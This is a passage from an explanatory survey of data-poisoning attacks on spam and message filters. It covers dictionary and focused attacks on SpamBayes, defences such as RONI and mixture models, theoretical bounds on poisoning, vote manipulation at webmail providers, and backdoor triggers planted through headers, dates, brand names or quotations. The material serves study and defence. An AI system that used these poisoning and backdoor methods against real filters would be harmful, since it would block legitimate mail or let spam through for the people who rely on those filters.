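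They took one word list from Aspell, an open-source spelling checker, and another from the most frequent words in Usenet discussions. They also simulated the ideal attack, which includes every possible token. When emails containing the 90,000 Usenet words made up 1% of the training mail, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of ham. Nelson's thesis gives 37%, along with rates for the other lists. Its rates include ham that the filter classified as unsure.

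| Words in each of 101 attack messages | Ham misclassified |
|---|---|
| Every possible token (simulated) | 96% |
| 90,000 most frequent Usenet words | 37% |
| 25,000 most frequent Usenet words | 19% |
| 98,568 words from the Aspell dictionary | 18% |

The Aspell list was the longest of the three real ones and did the least damage. It had only about 16,100 tokens in common with the TREC mail, whereas the longer Usenet list had about 26,600, including slang and common misspellings. The shorter Usenet list matched Aspell with a quarter of the words. Knowing how people write therefore helps an attacker, even if that knowledge comes from strangers' public posts. An attacker with full knowledge of the victim's vocabulary could do much more damage, 96% compared with 37%. Much of the difference presumably comes from names, jargon and other tokens that no public list contains. Paul Graham expected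 this personal vocabulary to protect users against added good words.

Nelson and colleagues judged that most users would gain nothing from a filter in this state, though they did not test how users react. The harm depends a good deal on what happens to unsure mail. In a later experiment on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% attack mail, the attack using the Usenet list made the filter classify 24% of ham as spam and another 29% as unsure. The combined 53% is higher than in the larger inboxes, probably because a filter trained on less mail has seen fewer of the words in a new message.

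### One percent of messages, most of the words

The 1% figure counts messages, and the attack messages were much longer than ordinary mail. Nelson and colleagues report that 204 attack messages, or 2% of the training mail, contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail when built from the Usenet word list, and 7 times as many with the Aspell dictionary. At 101 messages the ratios would be about half as large, but the attacker would still have supplied roughly three-quarters of all the tokens in the training data, in messages some 300 times as long as the average original message.

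Limiting message length would make the attack much easier to see, though it would not stop a determined attacker. A limit of 5,000 tokens would have excluded fewer than 1% of the ham messages in the collection, but real mail may be longer because the collection's creators had removed many attachments. Nelson notes that an attacker can split the dictionary across several messages. Under this limit, the 90,000 Usenet words would need 18 messages, and 101 copies of the list would need 1,818, which is about 15% of the training mail instead of 1%.

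### Blocking one particular message

The focused attack does not require very large messages. In an example from Nelson and colleagues, a contractor who wants to stop a customer from seeing rival bids sends the customer spam that mentions the competitors' names, products and employees. After retraining, the filter treats those words as signs of spam. If bids follow a standard template, the contractor can guess more of their wording.

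To test this, they picked 20 ham messages as targets and trained the filter on 5,000 others, half of them spam. They then added 300 attack messages, giving the attacker a fixed probability of guessing each word of the target. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter changed its verdict on 60% of the targets. The paper describes the 300 messages as 16% of the original training mail, but 300 is 6% of 5,000. Barreno (2008) repeats the 16% figure in the thesis *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* for an inbox of 10,000 messages, of which 300 is 3%.

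The results also vary with the set-up. In the 2008 paper, the filter misclassified 32% of targets when the attacker sent 100 messages and guessed half the words. In Nelson's thesis, it misclassified more than 90% with 101 attack messages in a larger inbox of 10,000. Nelson also gave the attacker a fixed share of each target's words and used only targets with more than 100 tokens. Long messages may be easier to block because they give the attacker more words to use, so the higher figure may not apply to short ones.

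The attack often only changed a message's classification to unsure. In Nelson's test on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, an attacker who knew 30% of the words in a target message got 5% of targets classified as spam and 65% as unsure. With 90% of the words, 79% were classified as spam. The difference matters to the contractor because a customer may well check the unsure folder before awarding a contract.

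The attack works with partial knowledge, even if the attacker misses many words, because including a word in the attack messages raises its spam score much more than leaving it out lowers it. The score of an omitted word falls slightly because the total amount of spam has grown and none of the new messages contain that word.

### When the filter learns attack mail as ham

Nelson's thesis also covers attacks in which the filter can learn attack mail as ham. In what Nelson calls a pseudospam attack, the spammer sends messages containing harmless text, such as newspaper articles, with headers like those of the spam to be sent later. Some users won't consider these messages spam, or won't bother to correct the filter when it lets them through. The filter then learns to associate the headers with ham.

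Without the attack, SpamBayes misclassified about 10% of the spammer's later messages, counting those it marked as unsure. When pseudospam made up 1% of the training mail, it misclassified more than 80%. The filter still caught other spam, which usually has different headers. The attack is therefore much closer to a planted backdoor than the dictionary attack is, with the header as the trigger. It also assumes that users will let a stranger's unsolicited articles into the ham, which Nelson considers less convincing.

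If users did label the articles as spam, the spammer still gained a little. The share of ordinary spam that the filter misclassified rose to nearly 15%.

### Testing each message before learning from it

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, which estimates how much a message would harm the filter before the filter is trained on it. The defender draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from existing mail, trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the new message, and compares their errors on the test messages. The defender does this for five random draws and averages the results. If the new message makes the filter much worse, the defender leaves it out of the training data.

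In a first trial they compared seven versions of the dictionary attack with 120 ordinary spam messages. Every attack message reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4, so a cut-off between the two numbers separated the attacks from the ordinary spam perfectly. The effects were large even for ordinary spam, probably because one message makes a big difference to a filter trained on only 20.

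A larger trial in Nelson's thesis used 100 training and 100 test messages at a time. RONI again rejected every dictionary message. With 1% attack mail from the Usenet list, it raised the share of ham that SpamBayes recognised from 47% to 95%. It also rejected about 3% of non-attack mail. Without an attack, removing this mail reduced the share of ham recognised from 97% to 95% but raised the share of spam caught from 80% to 87%, which suggests that some non-attack messages harm the filter more than they help it.

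RONI is far less effective against focused attacks, because it can detect only damage that shows up in its test messages. A dictionary message harms nearly all ham, so almost any test will reveal it, whereas a focused attack harms one message that has not arrived yet. RONI rejected 7% of the attack messages when the attacker knew 10% of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew all of them. Even with RONI, an attacker who knew every word kept 79% of targets from being classified as ham.

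On the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason suggested that RONI might be worth implementing against the less targeted attack. Van Gasse (2008), replying in the thread *interesting paper*, thought that training a filter by hand already involved something like it, "just intuitively". An automatic version takes a lot of computation because it trains several filters for each new message. It may also slow learning from the examples the filter most needs when spam changes. Nelson warns that RONI could reject the first examples of a new kind of spam because they differ from past spam and resemble some ham.

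### Moving the thresholds

The other defence in the 2008 paper leaves the attack mail in the training data and adjusts the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as ham, so ham may still score lower than spam even when both are above the usual thresholds. In that case, raising the thresholds can help separate them again.

To do so, Nelson and colleagues trained a filter on half the training mail and used it to score the other half. For each possible threshold *t*, they calculated

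$$g(t) = \frac{N_{S,<}(t)}{N_{S,<}(t) + N_{H,>}(t)}$$

where the numerator is the number of spam messages that score below *t*, and $N_{H,>}(t)$ is the number of ham messages that score above it. A low *t* lets little spam through but leaves a lot of ham above the line, so *g* is small. They set the lower threshold where *g* was 0.05 and the upper one where it was 0.95. A second version used 0.10 and 0.90.

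With these thresholds, the filter never classified ham as spam at any attack strength, and it labeled only a moderate amount of ham unsure. But it also labeled almost all spam unsure, even when attack mail was only 1% of the total. The user would have real messages back in the inbox but would have to sort nearly all the spam by hand, which is much of what the spammer wanted.

### Giving the attack a model of its own

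RONI needs mail that the defender knows to be clean. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018) object in *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks Against Naive Bayes Spam Filters* that such mail may not exist. If the attack was already in the data when the defender first trained the filter, the defender would have to consider an enormous number of ways to divide the spam into ordinary spam and attack messages.

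They trace the weakness to the fact that naive Bayes has only one description of spam, a single list of word probabilities. Attack messages full of hammy words distort that list. Their defence allows two lists:

$$P(x \mid \text{spam}) = \beta_1 \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{spam}, 1) + \beta_2 \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{spam}, 2)$$

Each component's product is the probability of the message's word counts under one list, and the weights β₁ and β₂ add up to 1. If the separation works, real spam ends up in the first component and the attack messages in the second.

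The method needs a good starting point. When no trusted model exists, Miller and colleagues start the first component from all the mail labelled as spam, including the attack, and the second from the word frequencies of ham, because attack messages resemble ham. The expectation-maximisation algorithm then alternates between estimating how likely each message is to belong to each component and recalculating the word probabilities from those estimates. Afterwards the defender discards a component if most of its messages look more like ham than spam. The method decides whether two components are justified using the Bayesian information criterion, which favours a closer fit to the data but penalises extra parameters.

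They tested this on about 16,000 training messages from the same TREC collection. In the retraining test, where the defender starts with clean models, the accuracy of ordinary naive Bayes fell rapidly once there were more than 20,000 attack messages, while the two-component filter stayed at about 90% even with 100,000. When attack messages were present from the start, the two filters performed about equally under weak attacks, and the two-component filter did far better under strong ones.

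Unlike the attack on SpamBayes, these attacks used messages as long as ordinary spam, and 20,000 of them made up more than half of the training mail. The filter was also different, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they fit the suspicion that the 1% result depended heavily on the size of the messages. Miller and colleagues tested attacks on ham in general, not on a single target, so their results don't show whether a second component would isolate a few hundred messages about one company's bid.

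Changes in ordinary spam could also complicate the defence, since new spam might need its own component. Miller and colleagues suggest that a defender could distinguish an attack from new spam because the attack should look more like ham.

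## Why the Enron mail corpus is easier to poison than other data

The dictionary attack disabled SpamBayes by poisoning 1% of its training mail. The legitimate mail in that experiment came from Enron, which probably helped the attack. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the effects of one set of attacks on several public datasets, with three poisoned examples added for every 100 clean ones. On a collection of spam and Enron mail, the classifier's error rate rose by 31.9 percentage points. On images of handwritten digits, it rose by only 2.4 points for telling 1 from 7 and 2.7 points for telling 6 from 9.

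All of these were linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. The figures are for support vector machines (SVMs), but logistic regression, another common linear method, gave similar results.

### The best possible attack

The digits might be hard to poison, or researchers might not have found the right attack yet. To separate these possibilities, Suya and colleagues defined the optimal attack. The attacker knows the distribution of clean data and how the victim trains the classifier, and wants to cause as many errors as possible on ordinary items. Poison may number at most a fraction ε of the clean examples, and every poisoned example must belong to a permitted set *C*, which for images might require each pixel to lie between black and white. The attacker then solves

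$$\max_{S_p \subseteq C,\; |S_p| \le \varepsilon |S_c|} \text{Risk}(h_p), \qquad h_p = \arg\min_h \sum_{(x,y) \in S_c \cup S_p} \ell(h; x, y)$$

where $S_c$ is the clean data, $S_p$ the poison, and Risk the error rate on new clean items.

Nobody can solve this exactly for thousands of features, because every change to the poison changes the classifier that the victim learns. Suya and colleagues therefore ran four of the best approximate attacks. The four mostly did about equally well on any one dataset, which suggests that the data matters more than the choice of attack. The digits could still be vulnerable to a better attack that all four missed. On Enron, several of the attacks did worse when given more poison, which an optimal attack never would under the paper's conditions.

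The Enron set is small. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) describe it as 4,137 training messages and 1,035 test messages, with counts of 5,116 words as features. An attacker adding poisoned messages equal to 3% of the training set therefore needs about 124, which was enough to raise the error rate from 2.9% to 34.8%.

Enron remains easy to poison even without its borderline messages. Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of messages closest to the clean classifier's boundary. The clean error rate on this filtered set was only 0.2%, slightly lower than for the digits 6 and 9, but the attack still raised it by 33.1 points. On Adult, a set of census records, the clean classifier got 21.5% wrong, but poisoning raised that by just 3.2 points. A classifier's accuracy on clean data is therefore a poor guide to how easily someone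 can poison it.

### A filter with one feature

Suya and colleagues derived the exact optimal attack on a classifier with a single feature, assuming that each class follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). Suppose the garden club's filter reduces every message to one number. Ham averages −5 and spam averages +5, each with a standard deviation of 1, and half of the mail is spam. The clean filter sets its threshold at 0 and almost never makes a mistake.

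It learns by minimising hinge loss, the penalty that SVMs use. The penalty is zero for a message at least one unit on the correct side of the threshold, and grows by 1 for every unit a message falls short of that point. A message 20 units on the wrong side therefore has a penalty of 21.

The attacker adds 3% poison, labelled spam but with very ham-like values. Each poisoned message pulls the threshold towards the ham. Each ham message on the wrong side of the threshold, or less than one unit from it, pulls back equally hard. The threshold settles where the two groups are the same size, at about −2.4, and the filter now gets 0.27% of mail wrong. If the standard deviation is 2 instead of 1, the clean filter gets 0.6% wrong, and the same amount of poison doubles this to 1.2%.

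These are small effects, but the attacker can do far more damage by making the filter reverse its rule and treat low values as spam. On clean mail the reversed rule costs 6 per message on average, because a typical message is then five units on the wrong side. The original rule costs almost nothing on clean mail, but it costs 1 + *u* for each poisoned message at the far end of a permitted range from −*u* to *u*. The filter switches to the reversed rule when

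$$0.03\,(1 + u) > 6$$

or when *u* is above 199. After that it gets nearly every message wrong. If the class averages are −2.5 and +2.5 instead, a range of about ±115 is enough.

The damage thus depends on how far apart the classes are, how much the items within each class vary, and how extreme a poisoned item may be. The example simplifies the last factor by fixing the size of the weight, so a wider range makes no difference until it allows a reversal. Suya and colleagues point out that if the weight can vary, extreme poison also makes the learner shrink it. This brings the scores of the two classes closer together, so a small shift of the threshold causes more errors.

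The mathematical analysis also assumes that the attacker can choose the labels. A spammer can easily send ham-like messages that people will label as spam, but a reversal also requires extremely spam-like messages labelled as ham, which are much harder to get into the training data.

### Word counts leave room for extreme messages

To measure the same three quantities in data with thousands of features, Suya and colleagues reduced each example to a single number, the clean classifier's weighted sum of its features. They divided the distance between the class averages by the standard deviation within classes, and separately by the width of the permitted range. Low ratios should mean the data is easy to poison.

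| Dataset | Clean error | Rise with 3% poison | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
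| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Enron does worst on both measures. Its class averages are only 1% of the permitted range apart, compared with 23% for the digits 1 and 7. This is probably because of how the features work. Pixel values range from white to black, and ordinary digits already contain both. In the Enron data, each word's count can be as high as its highest count in any message. A poisoned message can therefore combine the highest counts of every hammy word, which no real message comes close to doing. The very long messages in the dictionary attack relied on the same freedom.

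The table overstates the fit. Suya and colleagues calculated these ratios only on test items that the clean classifier got right. When they included the others, Adult's first ratio fell from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's, although Adult is hard to poison. They also say their main results show correlation, not causation. In one experiment, they let pixels in the poisoned images go up to ten times the valid maximum but left the clean images unchanged. Poisoning then raised the error for the digits 1 and 7 by 15.6 points, compared with 2.4 before. This is decent evidence that the permitted range matters, though such images could not exist.

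Removing extreme messages from the Enron training data with two standard outlier filters raised the second ratio from 0.01 to 0.11 and left the first at 1.18. The attack still increased the error rate by 25.6 points. That is four times the increase for the digits 4 and 9, whose second ratio is only slightly higher, so the overlap between Enron's ham and spam probably matters a lot too.

None of these experiments compared Enron with another company's mail. Other text data looks vulnerable too. Koh and colleagues raised the error rate on film reviews, also stored as word counts, from 12% to 29% with 3% poison, even with defences in place. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) tested eight datasets, including Spambase, an older collection of 4,601 messages. With 5% poison, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on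 Spambase, 13 on banknotes and 1.4 on breast cancer biopsies. They suggest that poison may gain influence from feature combinations that never occur in clean data, but they did not test this and warn against generalising from their results.

The choice of features can also change how vulnerable the same data is to poisoning. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from increasingly well-trained neural networks. As the features improved, the classes moved further apart relative to both their spread and the permitted range, and poisoning did less damage. The finding that Enron is easy to poison therefore applies to Enron mail represented as word counts.

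### An upper bound for any distribution

For data that does not follow bell curves, Suya and colleagues proved a limit on what any attacker can do to a linear classifier:

$$\text{Risk}(h_p^*) \le L(h_c) + \varepsilon \cdot \ell_M\big(\text{Size}_{w_c}(C)\big)$$

Here $h_p^*$ is the classifier after the optimal attack, $h_c$ is the clean classifier with weights $w_c$, *L* is the average penalty on clean data, and Size is the width of the permitted range along the clean classifier's score. The function $\ell_M$ gives the penalty for an item a given distance on the wrong side of the decision boundary, which for hinge loss is 1 plus the distance. The error rate after poisoning therefore cannot exceed the clean classifier's average penalty plus the poison budget times the worst penalty for one permitted item.

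The proof works because the learner could always have kept the clean classifier. Any classifier it learns instead must have a total penalty no higher than the clean one's, and each error on clean data adds at least 1 to the total.

The bound is often loose. In the one-feature example with a range of ±20, the second term is 0.03 × 41 = 1.23, so the bound allows an error rate of 100%, while the real rate is 0.27%. Suya and colleagues got tighter limits by looking for a better reference classifier than the clean one. Their limit for the digits 1 and 7 was about 20%. The best known attack on those digits reached only 3.6%, but the theory does not rule out a much stronger one.

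The bound also covers only average error on clean items. A planted backdoor or an attack on a single message barely changes that error, so a dataset that looks robust by this measure could still be vulnerable to both. The ratios don't carry over reliably to neural networks either. They ranked two image datasets correctly when the two networks had similar designs, but in the wrong order when one network was much deeper than the other.

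### Kearns and Li's bound

The limit Kearns and Li proved applies to any learner, linear or not. As *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) restates it, no learner can guarantee an error rate of ε once the attacker controls a randomly selected fraction ε/(1+ε) of the training examples.

A small example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the club's newsletter makes up 3% of its mail, and only the labels indicate to the learner whether it is ham. For every newsletter labelled ham, the attacker adds an identical copy labelled spam. The training data then contains equal numbers of each, so either classification could be wrong for 3% of the mail. The attacker supplies 3 messages for every 100 clean ones, or 0.03/1.03 of the total.

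That is also the budget in the Enron experiment, where the error rate rose by ten times as much. The two results are compatible because Kearns and Li's bound describes damage that even the best learner cannot avoid. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, notes that a learner can roughly match the bound just by minimizing mistakes on the training data. An SVM adds up distances instead of counting mistakes, so one extreme message can outweigh many ordinary ones. Much of the damage on Enron may therefore come from the learning method. The comparison is rough because the guarantee assumes plenty of data and an available rule that fits the clean data perfectly, while Enron has fewer training messages than features. Finding the linear rule with the fewest mistakes is also usually too slow in practice.

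Blanc's algorithm improves on the old limit by letting the classifier answer at random. In the newsletter example, a filter that calls the newsletter spam half the time misclassifies 1.5% of mail on average, whichever label is true. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved in 1999 that no learner can get the error below half the old limit, but with a reasonable amount of data they could only get it down to six-sevenths. Blanc's algorithm gets it down to half. Classifiers that don't answer at random can do about as well if no single item makes up a large share of the data.

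Blanc also considers a stronger attacker, who sees the clean sample before replacing a fraction η of it. The best achievable error is 1.5η, but it falls to η if the learner knows the distribution of unlabelled items. A clean sample without labels is enough to achieve this. Knowledge of the historical distribution usually helps the attacker, but it can also help a defender who has a store of mail that no attacker could have altered.

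### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

An attacker who wants to block one competitor's bid only needs the filter to misclassify that message, whatever its average error. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a separate limit for each item. If the most efficient learner needs *n* clean examples to classify the item correctly, the conjecture is that no defence can tolerate more than *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a training set of *N*, up to a constant factor. The intuition is that with more poison than this, any *n* examples drawn from the training set will probably include some of it.

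If the constant were 1 and the club had 10,000 messages, a kind of message that takes 200 examples to learn would withstand about 50 poisoned ones, while a kind that takes 5,000 would withstand two. Wang and colleagues proved the scaling for three simplified problems. In one, the classes are bell curves like those in the one-feature example, and an item almost equally close to two class averages takes more examples to learn and tolerates less poison.

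The attacker in the conjecture knows the clean distribution, as in Suya and colleagues' analysis, but can remove examples as well as add them. The conjecture also covers every learning method and doesn't limit how extreme the poison may be. Suya and colleagues object that *n* is usually unknown. They also object that adding up the worst cases for single items exaggerates the danger to a whole dataset, because poison that works against one item may not work against another. The permitted range of poison values can also matter when *n* does not change. In the experiment with impossibly bright pixels, the clean digits were as easy to learn as before, but the attack did over six times as much damage.

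Later work suggests that each item's vulnerability to poisoning is hard to measure exactly, but that approximate measurements are still useful. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can only change labels. They proved that finding exactly how many labels the attacker must change to alter the verdict on a chosen item is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers, so no known method is fast in every case. They calculate upper and lower limits on that number instead.

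Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, found that some items in a dataset are much easier to attack than others. They poisoned 1% of the training data for neural networks, trying to get each of 100 photographs of planes misclassified as each of nine other things. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of these attacks worked every time and 17% worked less than 40% of the time. Photographs that networks trained on clean data had classified correctly throughout training were harder to attack, so a defender could look for the most exposed items before any attack.

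## Attempts to mislead mail and message filters in use

The attacks on SpamBayes and the Enron data were experiments that researchers ran on stored mail. It is harder to find out whether spammers poison filters in use, because most of the evidence comes from companies that sell or run those filters.

### The dispute over Bayesian poisoning

Between 2004 and 2008, people who built filters argued about "Bayesian poisoning". In 2006, Graham-Cumming separated two meanings of the term. One is adding words to a spam message to get it delivered, which is usually evasion. The other is making innocent words look spammy so that the filter starts to block ordinary mail. Postini, which sold a different kind of filter, claimed that the first led to the second because users who corrected the filter's mistakes taught it to distrust good words. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said such tricks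 had "little (if any) success".

Henry Stern, Justin Mason and Michael Shepherd had tested the second effect in a 2004 technical report at Dalhousie University. According to Graham-Cumming, they added common English words to the spam they used for training and testing a filter. Out of every 100 messages the filter labeled as spam, the number that were legitimate rose from 16 to 33 in one test and from 6 to 16 in another. They proposed ignoring common words or treating them as neutral, since an attacker can guess them. Graham-Cumming concluded from all the published attacks that poisoning is "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

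In 2008 Nelson and colleagues disabled SpamBayes by controlling 1% of its training mail. Mason, a developer of the SpamAssassin filter, announced their paper on the SpamBayes mailing list, in the thread that Van Gasse later joined. Mason found the attack very similar to the one in the 2004 report and had not seen spammers use it in the four years since. Mason also wondered how big the attack messages had to be, and the attack did rely on very long ones.

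This is one developer's experience, but Mason had helped to publish the attack and would probably have recognised it. It also fits the fact that spammers had little to gain, since they would have had to poison personal filters one mailbox at a time. Spam padded with ordinary words did enter many people's training data in those years, but a paragraph of padding contains far fewer words than a whole dictionary.

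### False votes at webmail providers

A webmail provider's shared filter gives spammers a better reason to interfere with training. They can open or hijack accounts with the provider and mark their own mail as not spam.

In *The War Against Spam*, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen described how Gmail used such votes in its early years. Google counted how much spam and legitimate mail each domain, internet address or other source had sent, using automatic verdicts and users' "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" clicks. It used these counts to calculate a reputation score for each source, and immediately labelled mail from sources with very low scores as spam.

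Honest votes were scarce. Many users rarely or never reported anything, and many hardly ever looked in their spam folders, where they might have found legitimate mail. Taylor and colleagues warned that if fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, careless sampling could put most of those messages into the training data as legitimate mail. This can happen without an attacker. The shortage presumably also gives false "Not Spam" votes more influence, because there are few honest ones to outweigh them.

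Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of voting data from a large, unnamed webmail provider. They found that spammers were using bots on a large scale to control hijacked accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam, so that the addresses sending it could keep operating for longer. The researchers' detection method, which groups accounts by behaviour, identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts with a false positive rate of 0.17%. Existing clustering methods, designed to find bots that send spam, were only about a tenth as effective.

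Google reported similar attempts to mislead Gmail's filter. According to *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate, and Google counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein, who worked on fighting abuse at Google, shows them on a chart but doesn't explain how the company noticed them, how it knew they were malicious, or whether any of them got more spam delivered.

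Google's own account is good evidence that attempts happen, since only Google sees all the votes. It doesn't reliably show how often they succeed, because Google can count only the attempts it noticed and has little reason to publicise one that worked. The account is more believable because the voting data that Ramachandran and colleagues analysed shows the same tactic at a large provider several years earlier.

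Bursztein recommends three precautions:

- Limit how much of the training data can come from a small group of users or internet addresses, for instance by giving each further report from the same user less weight.
- Compare each new classifier with the old one before relying on it. A company can run both on the same traffic, try the new one on part of the traffic, or test it on past data.
- Keep a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal messages that every new classifier must get right.

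### Kaspersky's attack on its own filter

Kaspersky, the antivirus company, tried to poison one of its own mail classifiers and found weaknesses in all three precautions. *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, published on the company's research site, Securelist, describes the target, a neural network called DeepQuarantine. DeepQuarantine holds suspicious messages to give the rest of the anti-spam system time to develop new rules. The system then rescans each message and blocks or delivers it.

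DeepQuarantine uses only technical headers, the lines that mail programs add to a message. Its inputs are the order of the headers, the message's identifier and the name of the program that sent it. When the anti-spam system scans a message for a customer who has agreed to share data, it automatically sends the headers and its verdict to Kaspersky, and the verdict becomes the label in DeepQuarantine's training data.

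This means the labels can depend on evidence that the network doesn't receive. An attacker who wants a rival company's mail quarantined could send Kaspersky's customers obvious spam with headers like the rival's. The system would correctly label it spam because of its content, but DeepQuarantine doesn't receive the content, so it would learn to associate the rival's headers with spam. This is a clean-label attack, like the dictionary attack on SpamBayes.

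The testers simulated this by adding imitation headers, labelled as spam, to copies of the training and test data, so that they made up between 0.1% and 10% of each. In the first experiment, the message identifiers contained an imitation of the company's domain name and random characters elsewhere. When about 5% of the data was poisoned, the network tended strongly to quarantine the company's real mail. Securelist points out that with 100 million training messages, an attacker would need more than 5 million poisoned ones, which monitoring would probably detect.

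The second experiment needed only 0.1% poisoned examples, or about 100,000 messages on the same scale. Some mail programs write the time of sending into the message identifier, so the testers put the date Kaspersky would release the new version into the identifiers of the poisoned examples. This date was the trigger, and the victim's own mail program would add it on that day. With 1% poisoned examples, the network relied mostly on the date and also began to quarantine other companies' mail with similar identifiers.

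Neither attack noticeably changed precision or recall (the share of spam that the filter catches). This is partly because the test data contained the same proportion of poison, also labelled as spam, so flagging it counted as correct. The victim's real mail was also too small a share of the total to affect the averages much.

In the third experiment, the testers set the date a year ahead, since an attacker is unlikely to know when a new version will come out. The poison had no visible effect in any test before release. Securelist concludes that such an attack is almost impossible to detect and that trial runs on live traffic may also miss it. However, it reports no test on mail dated a year later, so the experiment doesn't show that the poison would have worked. Kaspersky might also have replaced the network by then with one trained on newer mail.

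On the other precautions, Securelist notes that an attacker can get around per-address limits by sending from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and that a golden dataset goes out of date as mail changes. The testers preferred to compare each new version with the last, but standard statistical tests were little help. Large samples showed significant differences even between two cleanly trained versions, and small samples often contained none of the victim's messages.

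They therefore measured how far the new version had shifted the scores of legitimate mail, using the Wasserstein distance. For scores between 0 and 1, its simplest form is

$$W = \int_0^1 \left|F_{\text{old}}(s) - F_{\text{new}}(s)\right| ds$$

where *F*(*s*) is the share of legitimate messages that score *s* or less. Suppose the garden club sends 1% of all legitimate mail, and poisoning raises its scores from 0.1 to 0.9 while everything else stays the same. The distance is 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008. To decide how large a distance is suspicious, the testers measured how much clean versions from different periods differed from each other.

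This check raised no alarm for clean versions and detected the attacks that took effect immediately. It missed the delayed attack because the scores had not yet changed. Victims that send little mail may also be hard to protect this way. If the club sent one legitimate message in 10,000, the distance would be only 0.00008, which could easily be mistaken for an ordinary difference between versions.

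The testers knew exactly which features the network used and put the poison directly into the data, so they did not show that an outsider could get that much spam through Kaspersky's collection system. Securelist also says the attack could cut the victim off from Kaspersky's customers, but its description of the quarantine implies that legitimate mail would arrive late unless a new rule blocked it.

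### Poisoning a text-message filter through public complaints

Some filters learn from people who aren't customers. For *SpamDam*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 76,577 spam text messages that people had complained about on Twitter and Weibo, and trained a classifier on these and older public collections. It was a research system, but anyone who could post a complaint could add to its training data. The researchers assumed that an attacker would control at most a few hundred accounts, compared with the 60,941 that had supplied the spam, and could fake at most 5% of the spam examples.

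In the untargeted attack, the attacker reports harmless messages as spam. Recall fell from 99.53% to 98.11% with 1% poison and to 97.93% with 5%, a loss of at most 1.60 percentage points. Nearly all of this loss appeared at 1%, so some of it may be ordinary variation between training runs. The share of harmless messages wrongly flagged hardly changed until the poison rate rose from 45% to 50%, when it jumped from about 6% to 26%.

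This is far less damage than 1% did to SpamBayes. The two classifiers work very differently, but message length probably matters too. The SpamBayes attackers could put a whole dictionary into each message. This classifier had a maximum text length of 80, so a fake report could not contain much more text than a real one.

A targeted version worked much better. Li and colleagues inserted a brand name, such as Google, into harmless messages and reported them as spam. An attacker could do the same to get a bank's texts blocked. They call this a reverse backdoor, because the trigger makes the classifier block harmless messages instead of admitting spam. With 1% poison, the classifier flagged up to 54% of new harmless messages containing the name, while its overall accuracy fell by only about 1.6 points. Above 15% poison, it flagged almost all of them.

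Li and colleagues also tried putting the brand name into real spam. The attack still had a high success rate with 5% poison or less, and it reduced overall accuracy slightly less than the first version did. It would also be harder to stop, since a person checking the reports would agree that each one was spam. They suggest using a list of brand names to clean the reports before training.

The 54% figure needs caution. The researchers had few harmless texts, so they used tweets instead, and their training data consisted mostly of spam. In a separate test with many more tweets, the unpoisoned classifier wrongly flagged 71% of the harmless items. For the first version of the backdoor attack, they used only tweets that the clean classifier had accepted, but many of these may have been borderline cases that a small change could cause to be flagged. Adding ordinary tweets to the training data as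 harmless examples cut the false alarm rate in the larger test to 0.74%. The researchers did not repeat the poisoning attacks on this better classifier, which might have been harder to fool.

### When the attacker trains the filter

An attacker who controls the labels can plant a nearly perfect backdoor. Roychoudhury and Veldanda (2023), in *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters*, studied a small business that gets its filter from a dishonest supplier. (A BadNet is a neural network that its supplier has secretly trained to respond to a trigger.) They added a closing quotation to 10% of the training spam, only about 70 messages or 2% of all the training mail, and relabelled those messages as ham.

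The filter then let through 100% of spam containing one quotation and 99.4% of spam containing another, while its accuracy on ordinary mail stayed at about 98%. Filters trained on clean data let through 12% and 25% of the same spam, respectively. Roychoudhury and Veldanda accept that the attack may not be relevant to companies such as Google and Microsoft, which train their own filters. A spammer who can only send mail or vote doesn't have this much control.

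### Reports from 2025 and 2026

A limited search of news, company publications and research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no report of poisoned training data in a deployed mail filter. This is weak evidence that no such poisoning occurs, because Kaspersky's experiments suggest that a careful attack could leave the usual performance figures unchanged, and a company that discovered an attack might not disclose it.

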